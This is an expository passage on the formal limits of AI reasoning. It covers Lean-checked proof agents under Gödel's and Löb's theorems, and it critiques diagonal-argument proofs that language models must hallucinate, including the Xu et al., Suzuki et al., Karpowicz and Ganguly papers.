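These difficulties largely disappear if we count as an AI agent's output only the statements whose proofs a proof checker such as Lean has accepted. Language-model agents wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues in 2026, for example. Such an agent may guess, contradict itself in its notes, or propose many wrong proofs, but none of this enters its output.

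A program can list every statement that such an agent could output, much as a program can list the theorems of PA. The program runs Lean's checker on every finite text, returning later to checks that take a long time, and prints each statement whose proof the checker accepts.

The list does not depend on the agent's weights or seed, which affect only how many of the statements the agent finds. If Lean's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, everything on the list is true. The agent's output satisfies E3 for the same reason.

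The agent may miss proofs, so its output may not be closed under logical deduction. We can fix this by making it alternate between its own proof attempts and the next text in the exhaustive search, so that it eventually outputs every statement on the list. The extra search would be useless in practice, but it would make the agent's output exactly the set of theorems of a formal system.

Gödel's theorems apply directly to this set. If Lean's logic is consistent, there are statements the agent can neither prove nor disprove, and it cannot prove that Lean's logic is consistent. These limits also hold without the exhaustive search, because a less thorough search finds no additional proofs. They hold for a language model of any size, as long as the checker stays the same. A language model whose proofs are checked by Lean is one of the few AI systems that fit Majumdar's assumption that the reasoning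 component is a formal theory.

Let □φ mean "Lean accepts some proof of φ". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ. Lean's language has no knowledge operator K, but if we interpret K as □, the agent is much like Alexander's truthful machine. The agent can state in arithmetic which program lists its theorems, but it cannot prove that this program lists only truths.

These limits affect very little of current mathematics. Lean's logic is at least as strong as ZFC, the system of set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their ordinary proofs. It therefore proves the consistency of PA and many other statements that PA cannot prove. Most of the arithmetical statements known to be beyond ZFC are ones that logicians constructed for the purpose, such as statements of consistency. Set theory has more natural examples, and the best known is the continuum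 hypothesis, which concerns the number of points on a line. ZFC can neither prove nor disprove it, but an agent can still prove that fact about ZFC, as mathematicians have already done in Lean. When an AI prover fails on an unsolved problem in number theory, the most likely explanation is that a proof exists and the prover did not find it.

A proof checker does not guarantee that a formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. If someone defines "prime" wrongly, Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The checker may also contain a bug, or someone may have added a false axiom. The check covers only the formal statements, so if the agent also explains its proof in English, the explanation can be wrong.

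### A proof that every language model hallucinates

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli tried to prove a limit on language models that work without a proof checker. They treat a model as a program that returns exactly one answer to every question. A *ground truth* is a function f that gives the one correct answer f(s) to each question s. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

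Their first theorem covers any collection of models that a program can list, such as all models with a polynomial limit on their running time. For each such collection, there is a computable ground truth relative to which every model in it hallucinates.

1. Each model has many versions, since it changes during training. A program can arrange all versions of all the models in a single list: version 0, version 1 and so on.
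2. Arrange all possible questions in a list as well: question 0, question 1 and so on.
3. Let the correct answer to question i be some text other than the answer that version i gives, for example the next text in alphabetical order.
4. Version 0 is now wrong about question 0, version 1 about question 1, and so on. So every version gets some question wrong.
5. The ground truth is computable. To find the answer to question i, run version i on it and take the next text.

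This is called a diagonal argument because it changes the answers along the diagonal of a table. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of *all* versions from 0 to i. The table shows both constructions, with single letters as answers.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | a | b | d |
| Version 1 | b | a | a |
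| Version 2 | a | b | c |
| Truth that differs from the diagonal | b | b | d |
| Truth that differs from all versions so far | b | c | b |

With the first truth, version 0 is wrong about question 0 but right about the other two. With the second, it is wrong about all three. In general, version k is wrong about every question from number k onwards.

No program can list all the computable functions that always return an answer, so this argument does not cover every possible model at once. Xu and colleagues therefore apply it to one model at a time, showing that for each model there is a computable ground truth on which every version of that model makes infinitely many errors.

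*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument for a list of "all computable LLMs", which it says exists because there are only countably many. If these are all the computable functions that always give an answer, this reasoning fails, because a set can be countable even though no program can list its members. If a program could list these functions, the diagonal function would be computable and therefore on the list, but it differs from every function on the list. The argument does work for the narrower class that the paper gives as an example, programs with a polynomial time limit.

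### Why the proof does not show that a model is wrong about our world

In this proof, the ground truth depends on the models. If question 0 is "What is 2 + 2?" and version 0 answers "4", some other answer counts as correct. The theorem therefore shows that every model is wrong in some possible world, which need not be ours.

For any fixed computable ground truth, some program computes it and so answers every question correctly. By the definition Xu and colleagues use, that program is a language model, and it never hallucinates. Their theorem rules out a single training procedure that eventually produces a perfect model for *every* computable ground truth. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world either, because their formal world is part of the real one. But this conclusion also requires the premise that the truth about the real world is one on which the model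 fails.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has to learn the order of a list of items, such as a ranking of films, from pairs that show which item comes first. The order need not follow any pattern, so the pairs the model has seen may not show how two other films compare. For each model, we can choose an order that makes its answers about some of these other pairs wrong. As with unknown birthdays, the model lacks the information and could say so.

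Xu and colleagues accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but say that one that answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". They also hold that their theorem does not apply to models with outside help, such as a database or a search engine, which is right if the help provides information about the particular ground truth. The theorem still applies to a model with a built-in calculator, because the two together are one program, and the same proof constructs another ground truth on which that program hallucinates.

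No program can decide correctly for every program whether that program stops. If a model answered every such question yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many, we could correct those answers with a finite table and solve the halting problem. So any model that always answers yes or no makes infinitely many errors. Unlike the ground truth in the diagonal argument, the truth about which programs stop is the same for every model. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about the programs it cannot settle, but its answers will then be incomplete.

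For models with a time limit, Xu and colleagues give the example of listing all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, more than any existing model can write out. But a model that replied that the list was too long would not be saying anything false.

### Infinitely many errors and a tiny error rate

Even infinitely many errors may be too rare to notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version of the diagonal theorem, in which a single ground truth makes every computable model err infinitely often. That truth cannot be computable, since a program for it would be a model that never erred. The paper also proves that the errors can be made as rare as one likes.

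To see how both results can be true, suppose that people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that it gets any given query wrong is only (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

The positive theorem uses a training method that only memorizes. The method sets a length beyond which questions are very rare, then collects enough correct examples to include, with high probability, nearly all the shorter questions people are likely to ask. The trained model looks up the answer if the question is among those examples, and otherwise returns an empty text. This works for any ground truth, computable or not.

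The method in Suzuki and colleagues' proof is impractical. An alphabet of 30 characters allows more than 10²⁹ texts of just 20 characters, and the examples must all be correct and come from the same distribution as the questions people will ask. But the method doesn't have to be practical to show that the diagonal argument puts no lower limit on how often a model errs. They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm.

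This is compatible with the bound for unknown birthdays, which concerns limited training data. With more data, fewer facts appear only once, and the bound falls. This bound is therefore more useful for predicting a model's errors than the diagonal theorem, which gives no error rate.

### Gödel as an analogy

Some impossibility results about hallucination do not come from logic at all. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, models a language model as an auction in which its internal components compete to influence the answer. When all the components contest the same relevant fact, the result cannot have four desirable properties together:

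- It reports the components' knowledge truthfully.
- It adds no confidence beyond what they supplied.
- Every relevant component remains willing to contribute.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Hallucination here means excess confidence, and an overconfident answer may well be true, so the theorem does not show that a model must violate E3. Karpowicz compares the result with Gödel's theorem, but presents the comparison as speculation to inspire future work, and the proofs neither rely on it nor establish it.

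In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) concludes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no agent with computable reasoning can achieve "deductive closure". This confuses closure with completeness. The theorems of Peano arithmetic are closed under deduction because they include everything that follows from the axioms, but they are incomplete because the axioms neither prove nor refute some arithmetical sentences. Gödel's theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that draws every conclusion its premises support.

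Ganguly suggests that language models go wrong in long chains of reasoning because small errors grow, as they do in a weather forecast, but calls this interpretation "illustrative rather than empirical". Incompleteness doesn't explain why a model miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK, since Peano arithmetic proves the right answer in a short calculation.
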